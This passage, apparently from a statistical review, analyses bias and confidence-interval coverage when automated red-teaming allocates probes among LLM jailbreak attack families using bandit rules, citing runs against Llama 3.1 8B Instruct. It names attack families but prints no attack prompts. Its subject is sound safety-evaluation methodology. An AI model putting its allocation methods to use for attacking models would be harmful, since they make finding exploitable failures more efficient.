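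For UCB, theory now gives the size of the bias in long tests. Chen and Lu (2025), in *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, worked out how strongly an arm's number of draws correlates with its own observed mean when there are two arms, and conjectured a formula for the bias. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, proved a version for any number of arms. If m ≥ 2 families tie for the highest failure rate p, the bias of each, in units of its standard error, is approximately

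−2(1 − 1/m)·√(p(1 − p)) / (c·√(ln T))

where c sets the size of UCB's exploration bonus, as before. For two families at 50% and the common choice c = √2, the bias after 1,000 probes is 0.13 standard errors, or 0.3 percentage points. After a million probes it is still 0.095 standard errors, because the logarithm grows so slowly. It affects the two ends of an interval differently. For tied arms with normal outcomes, Wang and colleagues find that the bias makes errors in one direction more likely and errors in the other less likely, with the main effects cancelling in a two-sided test.

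Bias is smaller for families that do not tie for first place. If a family is clearly less productive than the leader, its bias is of the order of the squared standard error, and the bias of a single clear leader is smaller still. The main problem with a weaker family's estimate is that it rests on few probes. A larger bonus reduces bias by making the allocation less sensitive to lucky streaks, but the tester then finds fewer failures. Doubling c halves the bias of tied families and roughly quadruples the number of failures the tester misses by probing weaker families. These results describe long tests, and the simulations above suggest that bias is worse in short ones.

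### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose that a tester sends independent probes from a single family and stops at the first failure. There is no choice between families here, so any bias comes from the stopping rule. If the failure arrives on probe N, the observed rate is 1/N. The chance that N = n is p(1 − p)^(n−1), so the average observed rate is

E[1/N] = Σ_n (1/n)·p(1 − p)^(n−1) = −p·ln(p)/(1 − p)

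using the series Σ xⁿ/n = −ln(1 − x) with x = 1 − p. Shin and colleagues use this case to show that stopping alone can bias an estimate upwards. With a true rate of 5%, the average observed rate is 15.8%, more than three times too high. Much of the excess comes from the runs in which one of the first few probes happens to succeed, since these record rates of 100%, 50% or 33%.

The Wald interval for this design is

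(1/N)·[1 ± 1.96·√(1 − 1/N)]

When testing stops at the first failure, on probe N, the 95% Wald interval misses a true failure rate of 5% in two situations. At N = 1, which happens in 5% of runs, the interval collapses to the single point 100%. At N = 59 or more, which happens in 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, of runs, its upper limit falls below 5%. Coverage is therefore 89.9%, which is closer to 95% than the bias might suggest because the intervals are so wide. For example, a first failure on the tenth probe gives an upper limit of 28.6% and a lower limit below zero.

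Most testers can also send only a limited number of probes. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, examine tests that end when the observed mean crosses an upper boundary or when the number of observations reaches a maximum. The observed mean is too high on average, both over all runs and over the runs that cross the boundary. It is too low on average over the runs that reach the maximum without crossing.

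One such test stops at the first failure or after 30 probes. At a true rate of 5%, 78.5% of runs produce a failure, and their observed rates average 19.5%. The other 21.5% record 0%, so the overall average is 15.3%. Although early stopping inflates the average, a recorded 0% is below the true rate, so it would be wrong to conclude that a family with no recorded failures is even safer than it looks. Shin and colleagues warn against the same inference about product prototypes that a company has tested and discarded.

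### Reporting the most productive family

Choosing which result to report creates a separate bias, often called the winner's curse. Suppose a tester sends 20 probes from each of ten families, all with a true failure rate of 10%. The schedule is fixed, so each family's observed rate is unbiased. Yet the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 21%, because the tester has selected the family in which chance produced the most failures.

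Under adaptive sampling, the winner's curse and the negative bias occur together. In the three-probe test with both true rates at 50%, if the tester reports only the family that received two probes, the table gives an average observed rate of (25 + 75 + 75 + 75)/4 = 62.5% for that family. The reported rate is therefore too high on average, even though each family's observed rate is too low on average over all runs. Both can be true because the reported family varies from run to run, depending on luck.

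In their 2019 paper on the sign of the bias, Shin and colleagues criticise the title of Nie and colleagues' paper because a practitioner might wrongly conclude from it that adaptive data always understate an effect. Nie and colleagues' theorem covers only a family named in advance and a test of fixed length. As a counterexample, Shin and colleagues prove that lil' UCB, run with its own stopping rule, always overstates the mean of the arm it reports as best, whatever the number of arms or their distributions.

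Their 2020 paper also shows that an arm's observed mean is too low on average in the runs where lil' UCB does not select it. The same pattern holds for sequential halving, which tests all remaining arms equally, drops the worse half and repeats. Looking back through a log for the moment when a family's observed rate peaked, which Shin and colleagues call rewinding, also selects on luck.

In a red-teaming report, the headline family's rate is therefore probably too high, and the rates of the families left out are probably too low. Probes that played no part in the selection avoid both errors but require a larger budget.

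### One attack family under four rules

The counts that Horal and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may illustrate this effect. Under epsilon-greedy, the Red-DAT family produced four failures in seven probes, or 57%, against 81% to 83% on 27 to 36 probes under the other three rules. The lowest rate comes from the rule that sent the fewest probes, as one would expect if the family produced few failures early on and the rule then chose it less often. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because the theory concerns averages over repeated runs, and Horal and colleagues report one run per rule. If the true rate were 83%, four or fewer failures in seven probes would still occur about 10% of the time by chance. Other families had higher rates under epsilon-greedy despite receiving fewer probes. Utility Coding Exploit produced failures on 55% of 29 round-robin probes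 and 83% of six epsilon-greedy probes, and MRT-Ferret did so on 89% of 28 and 100% of ten.

The allocation points towards chance. With ε = 0.3, about 60 of epsilon-greedy's 200 picks were random, or between eight and nine for each of the seven families. Every family except the leader, Code Completion, received between six and 11 probes. Red-DAT's seven probes were therefore probably almost all random picks, made regardless of how the family had performed. The counts also exclude the 200 round-robin conversations that came first, so bad luck in those could have reduced Red-DAT's later share without lowering the 57%. Testing for the bias would require running many complete campaigns under the same rule and comparing each family's average observed rate with its rate in a large non-adaptive sample.

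## When the Wald interval fails and when it holds

Whether an interval covers the true rate depends on the whole distribution of the error, and bias is only one feature of it. For attack family k, the Wald interval has close to 95% coverage if the standardised error

Z_k = √N_k·(p̂_k − p_k) / √(p_k(1 − p_k))

is approximately standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), because the interval misses p_k roughly when Z_k falls outside ±1.96. With independent probes, the textbook central limit theorem guarantees this in large samples. Adaptive probes produce martingale differences instead, which need a different theorem.

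### The martingale central limit theorem

By this theorem, a sum of many errors, each with mean zero given the history, is approximately normal if two conditions hold. Bibaut and Kallus give a standard version. Scale the errors so that their total variance should be about 1, and write X_t for the scaled error in round t. As the number of rounds T grows, the theorem requires:

- Negligible terms: the largest |X_t| tends to 0, and its expected square stays bounded.
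- Predictable total variance: the sum of the X_t² tends to 1, so that it is practically the same in every run.

A single outcome can change the number of failures by at most 1, so its effect becomes negligible after enough probes, but how many are enough depends on the failure rate. With 100 probes and a true rate of 2%, the number of failures has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 1.4, and one failure moves the total by 0.98/1.4 = 0.7 standard deviations. At a true rate of 30%, one failure moves it by 0.15 standard deviations. The Wald interval is therefore also unreliable under adaptive probing when failures are rare.

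The main problem with adaptive selection is that it can make the total variance unpredictable. For family k, the total variance is N_k·p_k(1 − p_k), where N_k is the number of probes the family receives, which changes from run to run. If luck in the early probes determines whether a family receives 100 probes or 800, nobody can predict its total variance.

### Lai and Wei's stability condition

Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, studied regression on data whose inputs may depend on earlier outputs, as in the control of a dynamic system. For a bandit, their condition for normality becomes a condition on the number of probes per family. In the form given by Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, a selection rule is stable if every family k has a non-random sequence n*_k(T) such that,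 as T grows,

N_k / n*_k(T) → 1 in probability, and n*_k(T) → ∞

Convergence in probability means that the chance of the ratio differing from 1 by more than any given margin tends to zero. The tester doesn't need to know the sequence, which may depend on the true failure rates and may grow slowly. For example, a family could receive only a few hundred of a million probes, provided that nearly every run gives it about the same number.

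Under a stable rule, Z_1, …, Z_K tend to independent standard normal variables. To see why for one family, write

Z_k = √(n*_k/N_k) · Σ (Y_t − p_k) / √(n*_k·p_k(1 − p_k))

where the sum runs over the probes from family k. Stability makes the first factor tend to 1. The second factor has a fixed denominator, and its total variance is N_k/n*_k, which also tends to 1, so the martingale central limit theorem applies.

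*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the result with an estimated standard deviation, as in the Wald formula, so the Wald interval's coverage approaches its nominal level. The same normal limit justifies the Wilson interval, which remains the better choice when failures are rare. Because the limits are independent across families, a stable rule also justifies the earlier standard error for a stated mixture of uses, even though the tester did not fix the split in advance.

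*Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) considers linear contextual bandits, in which the expected outcome depends on d measured features. If nothing further is known about the selection rule, a valid interval in this setting must be wider than the ordinary one by a factor of order √(d·log T). If the rule is stable, the ordinary interval is valid.

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) refines the condition by replacing a family's share of the probes with its average selection probability, (1/T)·Σ_t e_t(k). The two are identical for a deterministic rule such as UCB, but for a randomised rule the average probability excludes the random variation in individual draws.

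### Exploring first, then committing

Bibaut and Kallus use a two-family design to show how normality fails. For the first t₀ rounds, the tester picks each family with probability 1/2. After that, the tester picks the family with the higher observed mean with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. If the outcomes of both families have mean 0 and variance 1, chance alone decides which family leads after the first t₀ rounds.

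Consider first inverse probability weighting (IPW), which divides each observed outcome by its selection probability. The IPW estimate for family 1 is

(1/T)·Σ_t 1{A_t = 1}·Y_t / e_t(1)

where 1{A_t = 1} equals 1 if the tester picked family 1 and 0 otherwise. If the selection probability in some round is e, the term for that round is Y_t/e with probability e and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0 and its variance is e·(1/e²) = 1/e. After exploration, e is 1 − ε in half of all runs and ε in the other half. With t₀ fixed and T growing, the exploration rounds stop mattering, and √T times the error tends to an equal mixture of

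N(0, 1/(1 − ε)) and N(0, 1/ε)

For ε = 0.1, the two variances are 1.11 and 10. (The review's mixture formula gives 2.4 and 2.0, which contradicts the conditional variances stated just before it.) The overall variance is 5.56. An interval based on it would cover the true mean in about 93% of all runs, but it would miss in about 14% of the runs in which family 1 trailed after exploration and almost never in the others.

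The same thing happens with binary outcomes, where each term has variance p/e − p². For a 30% failure rate and 1,000 probes, the standard error of the IPW estimate is 1.6 percentage points if the family led after the first few rounds and 5.4 points if it trailed.

The plain observed mean does better in the same example. N₁ is close to either 0.9T or 0.1T, depending on which family led, so the rule is unstable, but √N₁ times the error of the mean still tends to a standard normal distribution. Dividing by the actual number of probes adjusts for the difference in variance between the two kinds of run, and the few early outcomes that determined N₁ have almost no weight in the final mean. Bibaut and Kallus find that this normality holds whenever t₀ grows like T^α with α below 1. With α = 1/2, the tester would explore for 1,000 rounds out of a million.

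Praharaj and Khamaru call stability "essentially necessary" for normality, but this example shows that it is not strictly necessary. Bibaut and Kallus point to a weaker condition, which allows the total variance to differ between runs as long as it carries almost no information about the individual outcomes.

An exploration phase that uses half the budget violates even this weaker condition. With ε = 0.1, family 1 receives about 0.25T probes during exploration, then 0.45T if it leads or 0.05T if it trails. A trailing family therefore ends with about 0.30T probes, five-sixths of them from the phase when poor results put it behind. A leading family ends with about 0.70T, so later probes heavily dilute its early luck. Under the limiting distribution that Bibaut and Kallus give, the standardised error averages +0.34 in runs where the family led and −0.52 in runs where it trailed. The overall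 average is −0.09, and the distribution is not normal.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) opens with a simulated experiment of a million rounds, split 50/50 between two arms in the first half and 90/10 in favour of the leading arm in the second. Over a million repetitions, the observed mean of the first arm was too low on average. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) removed this bias, but its estimates had a heavy-tailed, non-normal distribution.

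The limiting distribution also shows why even a million rounds did not help. The observed mean has a bias of about −0.27/√T and a standard deviation of about 1.52/√T. Both shrink at the same rate, so the bias stays at 18% of the standard deviation however many rounds are run.

The Wald interval can keep its coverage even when normality fails. When two families are exactly tied in this design, the two-sided 95% interval still covers the true mean in 95% of long runs, because the distortion only moves errors from one side to the other. The interval lies entirely below the true mean in 2.8% of runs and entirely above it in 2.2%.

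The problem is worse for one-sided limits, and a developer needs an upper limit to show that a failure rate is below some threshold. A nominal 95% upper limit should fall below the true mean in 5% of runs. It does so in 5.6% of all runs, but in 9.5% of the runs in which the family trailed after exploration and the rule set it aside as unproductive.

### Ties under bandit rules

Bandit rules update their choices many times instead of once. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, analyse rules that update between batches of n probes. They fix the number of batches and let n grow. They also clip the selection probabilities, keeping them between two limits such as 5% and 95%, so that both families always receive some probes.

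If the two failure rates differ, the difference between the observed rates is asymptotically normal under Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and UCB. A large first batch almost always identifies the more productive family, after which the selection probabilities settle. For example, an epsilon-greedy run with ε = 0.1 might send 25 batches of 100 probes to two families, with the first batch split equally. If the same family leads after every batch, it receives about 50 + 24 × 95 = 2,330 probes and the other about 170, with little variation between runs.

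If the two families have the same failure rate, the selection probabilities don't converge to fixed values. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of picking family 1 in the second batch is approximately Φ(z) before clipping. Here z is the difference between the two observed failure rates in the first batch, divided by its standard error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the true rates are equal, z is standard normal, so Φ(z) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Family 1 is therefore as likely to receive about 10% of the second batch as about 50% or 90%.

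Zhang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two observed means is then not asymptotically normal. They also prove that, under epsilon-greedy and clipped UCB, the observed mean of a single family is not asymptotically normal at a tie either. All these proofs assume two batches and normally distributed outcomes. With two batches, epsilon-greedy is the same design as exploring for half the budget and then committing.

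Adaptive sampling can reduce an interval's coverage as well as make the estimate non-normal. Zhang and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling for 25 batches, with selection probabilities clipped at 5% and 95%. When the difference between the two means was small relative to the standard deviation of an outcome, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time.

Hadad and colleagues ran a version of Thompson sampling on three arms for up to 100,000 rounds. Ordinary intervals around the observed means had "severe under-coverage" when the arms were equal or nearly equal. The bias of the weakest arm's mean was largest when the gaps were small but not zero, with true means of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, because the rule usually sampled that arm for a while before abandoning it. With means of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the weakest arm received only about 50 observations, but most came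 before the rule had adapted much, so the bias was smaller. Coverage probably falls further than in a design with a single decision because a rule that updates constantly has many chances to abandon an arm just after a run of low results.

The problem also occurs with other rules and estimators. In *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data*, Lin, Khamaru and Wainwright (2025) used a bandit algorithm for high-dimensional regression to collect 950 observations, and repeated this 1,000 times. The standardised errors averaged −0.07, and the intervals consistently fell short of their target coverage. A shift that small would alone lower 95% coverage by less than 0.1 percentage points, so most of the shortfall must come from the spread or shape of the errors.

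### Near-ties at any sample size

Two attack families hardly ever have exactly the same failure rate, so it might seem that a tester could ignore ties and simply collect more data. The formula for Thompson sampling shows why this may not work. If the true gap is Δ and a single outcome has standard deviation σ, the average of z after the first batch is about

√n·Δ / (2σ)

For failure rates near 30%, σ is about 0.46. The average z is 1 for a batch of 100 probes with a gap of 9.2 percentage points, and also for a batch of 10,000 with a gap of 0.92 points. In either case, the better family's selection probability for the second batch ranges from 39% to 99% across the middle 80% of runs. A larger batch can reliably detect the 9.2-point gap, but the selection probability then varies just as widely at smaller gaps.

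Statisticians call this non-uniform convergence. For any fixed non-zero gap, coverage tends to 95% as the sample grows, but the sample size needed to come within, say, one point of 95% can grow without limit as the gap shrinks. Zhang and colleagues state that in their setting, for every batch size, there is some non-zero gap at which the normal approximation is poor. The tester doesn't know the gap, so they can't tell from the sample size alone whether the interval is reliable.

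Near-ties between attack families occur in red-teaming. In Horal and colleagues' round-robin test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, six of the seven families had observed failure rates between 79% and 93% on 28 or 29 probes each. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is about nine percentage points, so the largest gap among the six is about 1.5 standard errors. Thompson sampling's strong preference for Code Completion may therefore have been largely luck, and another run could easily have favoured a different family.

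Modifying a rule to handle exact ties does not remove the problem. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) constructs a variant of Thompson sampling that splits its choices equally whenever the two estimated means are closer than a threshold that shrinks as the test continues. The variant behaves predictably for any fixed pair of means, including a tied pair, but this guarantee fails if the true gap between the means shrinks at the same rate as the threshold.

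### Why the bootstrap does not rescue the interval

The simplest bootstrap for one attack family does not assume normality, but it ignores adaptive selection just as the Wald interval does. It resamples the family's N_k recorded outcomes, which keeps N_k fixed and treats the outcomes as independent. In large samples, the resulting interval is nearly the same as the Wald interval.

A more careful version simulates the whole test, including the selection rule. Bibaut and Kallus describe a 1999 proposal by Rosenberger and Hu along these lines. The tester estimates every family's rate, simulates the adaptive test many times as if those estimates were the true rates, and constructs intervals from the results. The simulation reproduces the effects of selection, but for the estimated gap instead of the true one.

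Suppose two families both have a true failure rate of 30% and the tester has sent 100 probes to each. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of 6.5 points, and half the time it is at least 4.4 points in either direction. If the bootstrap simulates a gap of 4.4 points, the better family leads after 100 probes each in about 75% of runs, although the two families are in fact equally likely to lead. With 10,000 probes each, the typical estimated gap falls to 0.44 points, but the better family in the simulation still leads in about 75% of runs. The distribution of the error depends on √n times the gap, and the bootstrap's error in that product does not shrink as n grows.

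Zhang and colleagues note that bootstrap validity relies on uniform convergence, which is missing here. Similar failures occur with non-adaptive data. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) proves that the bootstrap is inconsistent for estimators that are sensitive to small uniform perturbations. *Tie-respecting bootstrap methods for estimating distributions of sets and functions of eigenvalues* (2009) discusses near-ties between eigenvalues, which measure how much a data set varies in different directions. It reports that the bootstrap generally performs poorly in the uniform sense, but says that the difficulty is probably inherent in the problem and that no other known method does better.

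### When the ordinary interval is safe

The Wald interval works well if a clear leader emerges early. Suppose two families of probes have failure rates of 10% and 40%. The tester sends 50 probes to each, then assigns each of the next 900 at random, with a 90% chance of going to the family with more failures so far and a 10% chance of going to the other. The chance that the wrong family leads after the first 100 probes is well under 1 in 1,000. In practically every run, the 40% family finishes with about 860 probes and the 10% family with about 140, each give or take nine. The counts are as predictable as if the tester had chosen families at random with fixed probabilities from the start of those 900 probes.

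If the failure rates are 10% and 15%, the wrong family leads in more than a fifth of runs, and the final counts are then reversed. Even when there is a clear leader, a family can still have too few probes. At a 10% failure rate, the weaker family's 140 probes produce about 14 failures, which is enough for a Wilson interval, but the interval is wide.

Adaptivity can also fade during a test. Hadad and colleagues note that if selection probabilities quickly converge to constants, a long experiment is practically the same as one that used those constants from the start. Epsilon-greedy's probabilities eventually become constant if one family is best, but how soon depends on the gaps between families, which the tester does not know. Testers also tend to choose adaptive methods because their budgets are small, so they rarely collect much data after convergence. For these reasons, Hadad and colleagues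 regard estimators that are valid only after convergence as brittle.

The Wald interval is more reliable for the pooled failure rate than for the rates of individual families if the target is the average failure rate over the probes actually sent. If all families have the same failure rate p, every probe fails with probability p whatever the history. The pooled outcomes are then independent, and the interval works as well as it would with a fixed list of probes. If the families' rates are nearly equal, the interval loses little accuracy, because replacing a probe from one family with a probe from another hardly changes the variance.

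If the families differ widely, the pooled Wald interval tends to be slightly too wide, because p̂(1 − p̂) includes variation between families as well as within them. In the earlier example with failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20% and a 10/10/80 split, the excess is less than 2% of the width. A tester who needs a reliable interval for each family can choose a selection rule whose probe counts settle even when families have equal failure rates, since clear gaps between the rates are not guaranteed.

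## Selection rules that keep ordinary intervals valid

A developer who builds an automated attacker can choose the rule that allocates its probes. If the rule is stable even when families have equal failure rates, the tester can use an ordinary Wald or Wilson interval, at least in large samples. Stability depends mainly on how strongly the rule favours little-tested families compared with the chance variation in their observed failure rates.

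### UCB

Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, study UCB with a bonus of √(2 log T / N_k), which requires the tester to fix the total number of probes T in advance. They prove that this rule is stable for any fixed number of families, with or without ties, so the coverage of Wald intervals approaches its nominal level as T grows. The proof only requires that the outcomes have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and binary outcomes always meet this condition.

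Each probe shrinks the chosen family's bonus, so the families' indices (observed rate plus bonus) stay nearly level. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, express the resulting counts n*_k as "balancing" equations:

p_1 + b/√n*_1 = … = p_K + b/√n*_K, with Σ_k n*_k = T and b = √(2 log T)

These equations use the true failure rates instead of the observed ones, so their solution is the same in every run. The table shows the solution for the earlier example of three families with failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%.

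| True failure rate | Probes out of 1,000 | Expected failures | Probes out of 1,000,000 | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 135 | 3 | 805 | 16 |
| 5% | 164 | 8 | 1,146 | 57 |
| 20% | 701 | 140 | 998,049 | 199,610 |

The equations can leave out random error in the observed means because the bonus eventually becomes large relative to it. For outcomes with standard deviation 1, the largest deviations of an observed mean over a long run are about √(2 log log T / N_k). A bonus of q/√N_k gives stability if q grows faster than √(2 log log T). Praharaj and Khamaru credit this general condition to Khamaru and Zhang and to *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024).

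The margin widens very slowly. As the number of probes rises from 1,000 to a million, √(2 log T) grows from 3.7 to 5.3 and √(2 log log T) from 2.0 to 2.3. Suppose two families both have a failure rate of 30% and the tester sends 1,000 probes. The balancing equations give each family 500, but if one observed rate leads by one standard error, the split shifts to about 587 and 413, a 17% change in each count. After a million probes, a lead of one standard error still changes each count by 12%. Khamaru and Zhang's proof is also asymptotic. It relies on an event whose probability is at least 1 − 6/log T. That bound is only 13% for 1,000 probes and 57% for a million, although the true probability may be much higher.

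UCB still does much better than a greedy rule. When Khamaru and Zhang simulated two tied arms with normal outcomes 5,000 times, the standardised error of an arm's mean was close to normal under UCB but clearly not under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1.

Ordinary intervals are harder to justify when there are many families. Khamaru and Zhang let the number of families K grow with the number of trials T, but only if log K / log T tends to 0 and many of the families are close to the best. An attacker that chooses among 500 families in 10,000 trials has a ratio of 0.67, which is far from 0, and if only a few families are productive, it fails the second condition too.

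### Thompson sampling

The normal version of Thompson sampling draws an index for each family from a normal distribution with mean p̂_k and variance σ²/N_k, then probes the family with the highest draw. Han (2026) proves in *Thompson sampling* that the number of probes a family receives is predictable if and only if the family does not tie with another for the highest rate. A family whose rate is Δ below the best receives about 2σ²·log T/Δ² probes in nearly every run. Tied families split the rest of the budget in proportions that remain random however long the test runs.

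For tied families, the standardised error converges to a skewed distribution, whose quantiles Han obtained by simulation. With two tied families, the middle 95% runs from −2.57 to 1.90, compared with ±1.96 for a standard normal distribution. Interpolating between Han's quantiles gives a coverage of about 90% for the ordinary 95% interval. A nominal 95% upper limit falls below the true mean in about 12% of runs instead of 5%.

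These quantiles also suggest a corrected interval for two tied families, from p̂_k − 1.90s to p̂_k + 2.57s, where s = σ/√N_k. This interval has the right coverage, but Han's printed formula puts the 2.57 on the lower side, which would reduce coverage to about 91%. In Han's 20,000-round simulations with two or three tied arms, corrected intervals had valid coverage, while ordinary intervals for the tied arms had coverage well below the nominal level, though each setting had only 100 runs.

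A tester doesn't know whether families tie, but the quantiles change little between two and six tied families. Extending the interval 1.96s downwards and 2.57s upwards would therefore work for both tied and clearly separated families, but would make it 16% wider. Han's theorem doesn't cover near-ties, because it applies when the differences between families stay fixed as T grows. Every family also has the same noise level in Han's model, and a full account of stability for binary outcomes is still an open problem.

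### Adding optimism to Thompson sampling

Another approach is to change the rule so that tied families receive equal shares. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* explains the problem with two tied arms whose outcomes have variance 1. Let W_k be the standardised error of arm k's observed mean, and multiply the variance of every draw by a factor v. After t rounds, the chance of choosing arm 1 next is

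Φ((√(N_2/t)·W_1 − √(N_1/t)·W_2) / √v)

The errors W_1 and W_2 do not shrink as data accumulate. In ordinary Thompson sampling, v is 1, so chance continues to affect the allocation. As v grows, the allocation probability approaches 1/2.

*Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) introduced this variance inflation, with a factor that must grow faster than 2 log log T. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling* proves that any factor v that grows without limit is enough, provided that v·(log T)²/T tends to 0. The result holds for any number of tied families. The paper also proves stability for a second rule, which leaves the variance unchanged and adds a bonus of √(2β log T / N_k) to each draw. β must also grow without limit, but more slowly than T/log T.

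Under both rules, m tied families receive about T/m probes each. A family whose failure rate is Δ below the best family's receives about 2v·log(T/v)/Δ² probes under variance inflation and 2β·log T/Δ² under the added bonus. Both rules increase regret, the number of failures the tester misses by not sending every probe to the best family. The upper bound on regret rises by a factor of roughly v under variance inflation and β under the added bonus.

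The paper's simulations used six arms with means of 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, normal noise with standard deviation 1, and 5,000 runs. Interval coverage was clearly below 95% at every test length with ordinary Thompson sampling, but close to 95% with both modified rules. In a one-sided test of whether one tied arm was better than another, ordinary Thompson sampling produced too many false positives. The modified rules kept the false positive rate near the intended 5% and were better at detecting real differences.

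In theory, v and β may grow arbitrarily slowly, but the simulations use (1 + log log T)² for both, which is 8.6 for 1,000 probes. At that value, the bonus rule would send about 254, 278 and 468 probes to the three families in the table and find about 113 failures, compared with about 151 for UCB and 90 for equal allocation. A red-teamer could use a smaller bonus, because binary outcomes have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, but the paper includes no simulations of that setting. The theorem also assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every family, which is not true of binary outcomes with different failure rates.

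### Why the most efficient rules are unstable

UCB's worst-case regret is of order √(KT log T), slightly above the best possible order, √(KT). Rules that reach the lower order are called minimax-optimal. The best known, MOSS, replaces UCB's bonus with

√(max{0, log(T/(K·N_k))} / N_k)

The MOSS bonus falls to zero once a family has received T/K probes. With two families and a total of 1,000 probes, the bonus is 5.3 percentage points after 250 probes from a family, compared with 23.5 points for UCB. If the failure rate is 30%, the standard error of the family's observed rate after those 250 probes is 2.9 points, so chance can easily outweigh the difference between two MOSS bonuses.

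Praharaj and Khamaru prove that MOSS and eight related minimax-optimal rules are unstable when all families have identical outcome distributions. For two families, they consider the test after a quarter of the probes, when a stable rule would have produced nearly equal counts. But with a probability that does not vanish as the number of probes T grows, one family's index has just dropped below a certain line and the other's stays above it until the end. The rule then sends every remaining probe to one family, which finishes with at least 75% of the total instead of 50%. In simulations with two identical arms, 10,000 rounds and 5,000 runs, Wald intervals substantially under-covered for all nine rules.

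Praharaj and Khamaru asked whether any optimistic rule could be both stable and minimax-optimal. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* shows that no rule, even a randomised one, can combine a slightly stronger form of stability with regret of at most a constant times √T. When families tie, regret is the same however the tester divides probes among them, so minimising regret alone does not keep the division predictable.

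The paper's own rule modifies EXP3, which keeps a selection probability for each family and updates it after each outcome. A penalty of −λ·Σ_k log e(k), where e(k) is the selection probability of family k, makes equal shares the unique best choice for tied families. Regret rises only by a power of log T, and each family receives at least on the order of √T probes. The result also holds with corrupted outcomes if the total corruption stays sufficiently below √T. A judge that misreads a fixed 1% of responses exceeds this limit in a long test, because its errors grow in proportion to T.

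One suggested minimum selection probability is (log T)²/√T, where T is the number of probes. With seven families, this minimum must be below 1/7, so the rule needs more than two million probes. The paper reports near-nominal coverage for binary outcomes with three families and 100,000 probes. However, the minimum probability it states for those simulations works out to 4.8, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the simulations must have used a different value.

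### Families described by features

A red-teamer with hundreds of possible attacks may describe each by a few features, such as its language, length and use of role-play, and assume that its failure rate is a weighted sum of these features. Each probe then gives information about every attack that shares its features. The red-teamer wants an interval for some combination of the d unknown weights, such as the predicted failure rate of one attack.

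*Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* compares two intervals for this problem. The ordinary one multiplies the standard error by 1.96. The standard interval that allows any selection rule multiplies it by approximately

√(d·log T + log(1/α)) + 1

where 1 − α is the nominal coverage, and the features, weights, noise and regularisation have unit scale. With ten features and 1,000 probes, the multiplier is 9.5, so the interval is almost five times as wide. The paper cites proofs that no method can avoid this "price of adaptivity", of order √(d·log T), in the worst case when d is at least 2.

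A stable rule avoids the wider intervals of the general method because it excludes the worst case. With features, stability means that the matrix Σ_t x_t·x_tᵀ, where x_t holds the features of probe t, approaches a non-random matrix. The paper achieves this with a penalised version of EXP4, which mixes several fixed policies and adjusts their weights after each outcome. In red-teaming, each round could draw a harmful request at random, and each policy could be a fixed way of matching attack styles to requests. The paper proves that this rule is stable and that its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. In its simulations, with 500 and 3,000 rounds and 1,200 runs each, the errors were approximately normal and the intervals were much narrower than those from the general method.

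Binary outcomes do not meet the theorem's assumption of constant noise variance. The variance p(1 − p) rises about eightfold as the failure rate p goes from 2% to 20%. A standard error based on one common variance would be wrong even for a fixed list of prompts, so the tester would need one that allows unequal variances.

Fan and colleagues prove normality for LinUCB, the extension of UCB to features, when the tester may choose any feature vector of length at most 1 (the unit ball). Their confidence sets are narrower than the general ones by a factor of order √(log T). But LinUCB concentrates on the most productive direction, so the error shrinks like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, instead of T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many probes instead of four. The setting is also far from red-teaming. A tester cannot choose every point in the unit ball, because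 features such as role-play are either present in a prompt or absent, and a weighted sum over the whole ball takes negative values, which cannot be failure rates.

*Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) notes that stability of the whole matrix is not known to hold for linear contextual bandits in general. The paper uses a weaker condition, which requires information to accumulate predictably only in the direction of the quantity being estimated, and shows that LinUCB meets this condition.

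### Applying the remedy to red-teaming

For K separate families and binary outcomes, UCB has the most directly applicable guarantee. Horal and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit the theory. In the second 200 conversations, UCB assigned between 13 and 57 conversations to each of the six families with similar failure rates, while Thompson sampling assigned between 0 and 121, though each rule was run only once.

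Rare failures are the main weakness of this approach. In the table, multiplying the budget by 1,000 gives the 2% family only six times as many probes, so its normal approximation improves very slowly. With a budget of 1,000, the family has a 9% chance of showing no failures, and the tester then needs the Wilson interval, which extends to 3.1%. UCB makes this outcome slightly more likely, because a family without failures has a lower index and receives about 119 probes instead of 135. Halving the bonus to find more failures elsewhere raises the chance to 36%, because the family then receives only about 50 probes if none of them finds a failure.

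A tester who needs a dependable limit for a family that rarely produces failures can reserve a fixed number of probes for it at the start. The outcomes of those probes are independent trials, so a Clopper-Pearson interval based on them alone is valid however the rule selects later probes. Reserving probes leaves less of the budget for families that produce more failures.

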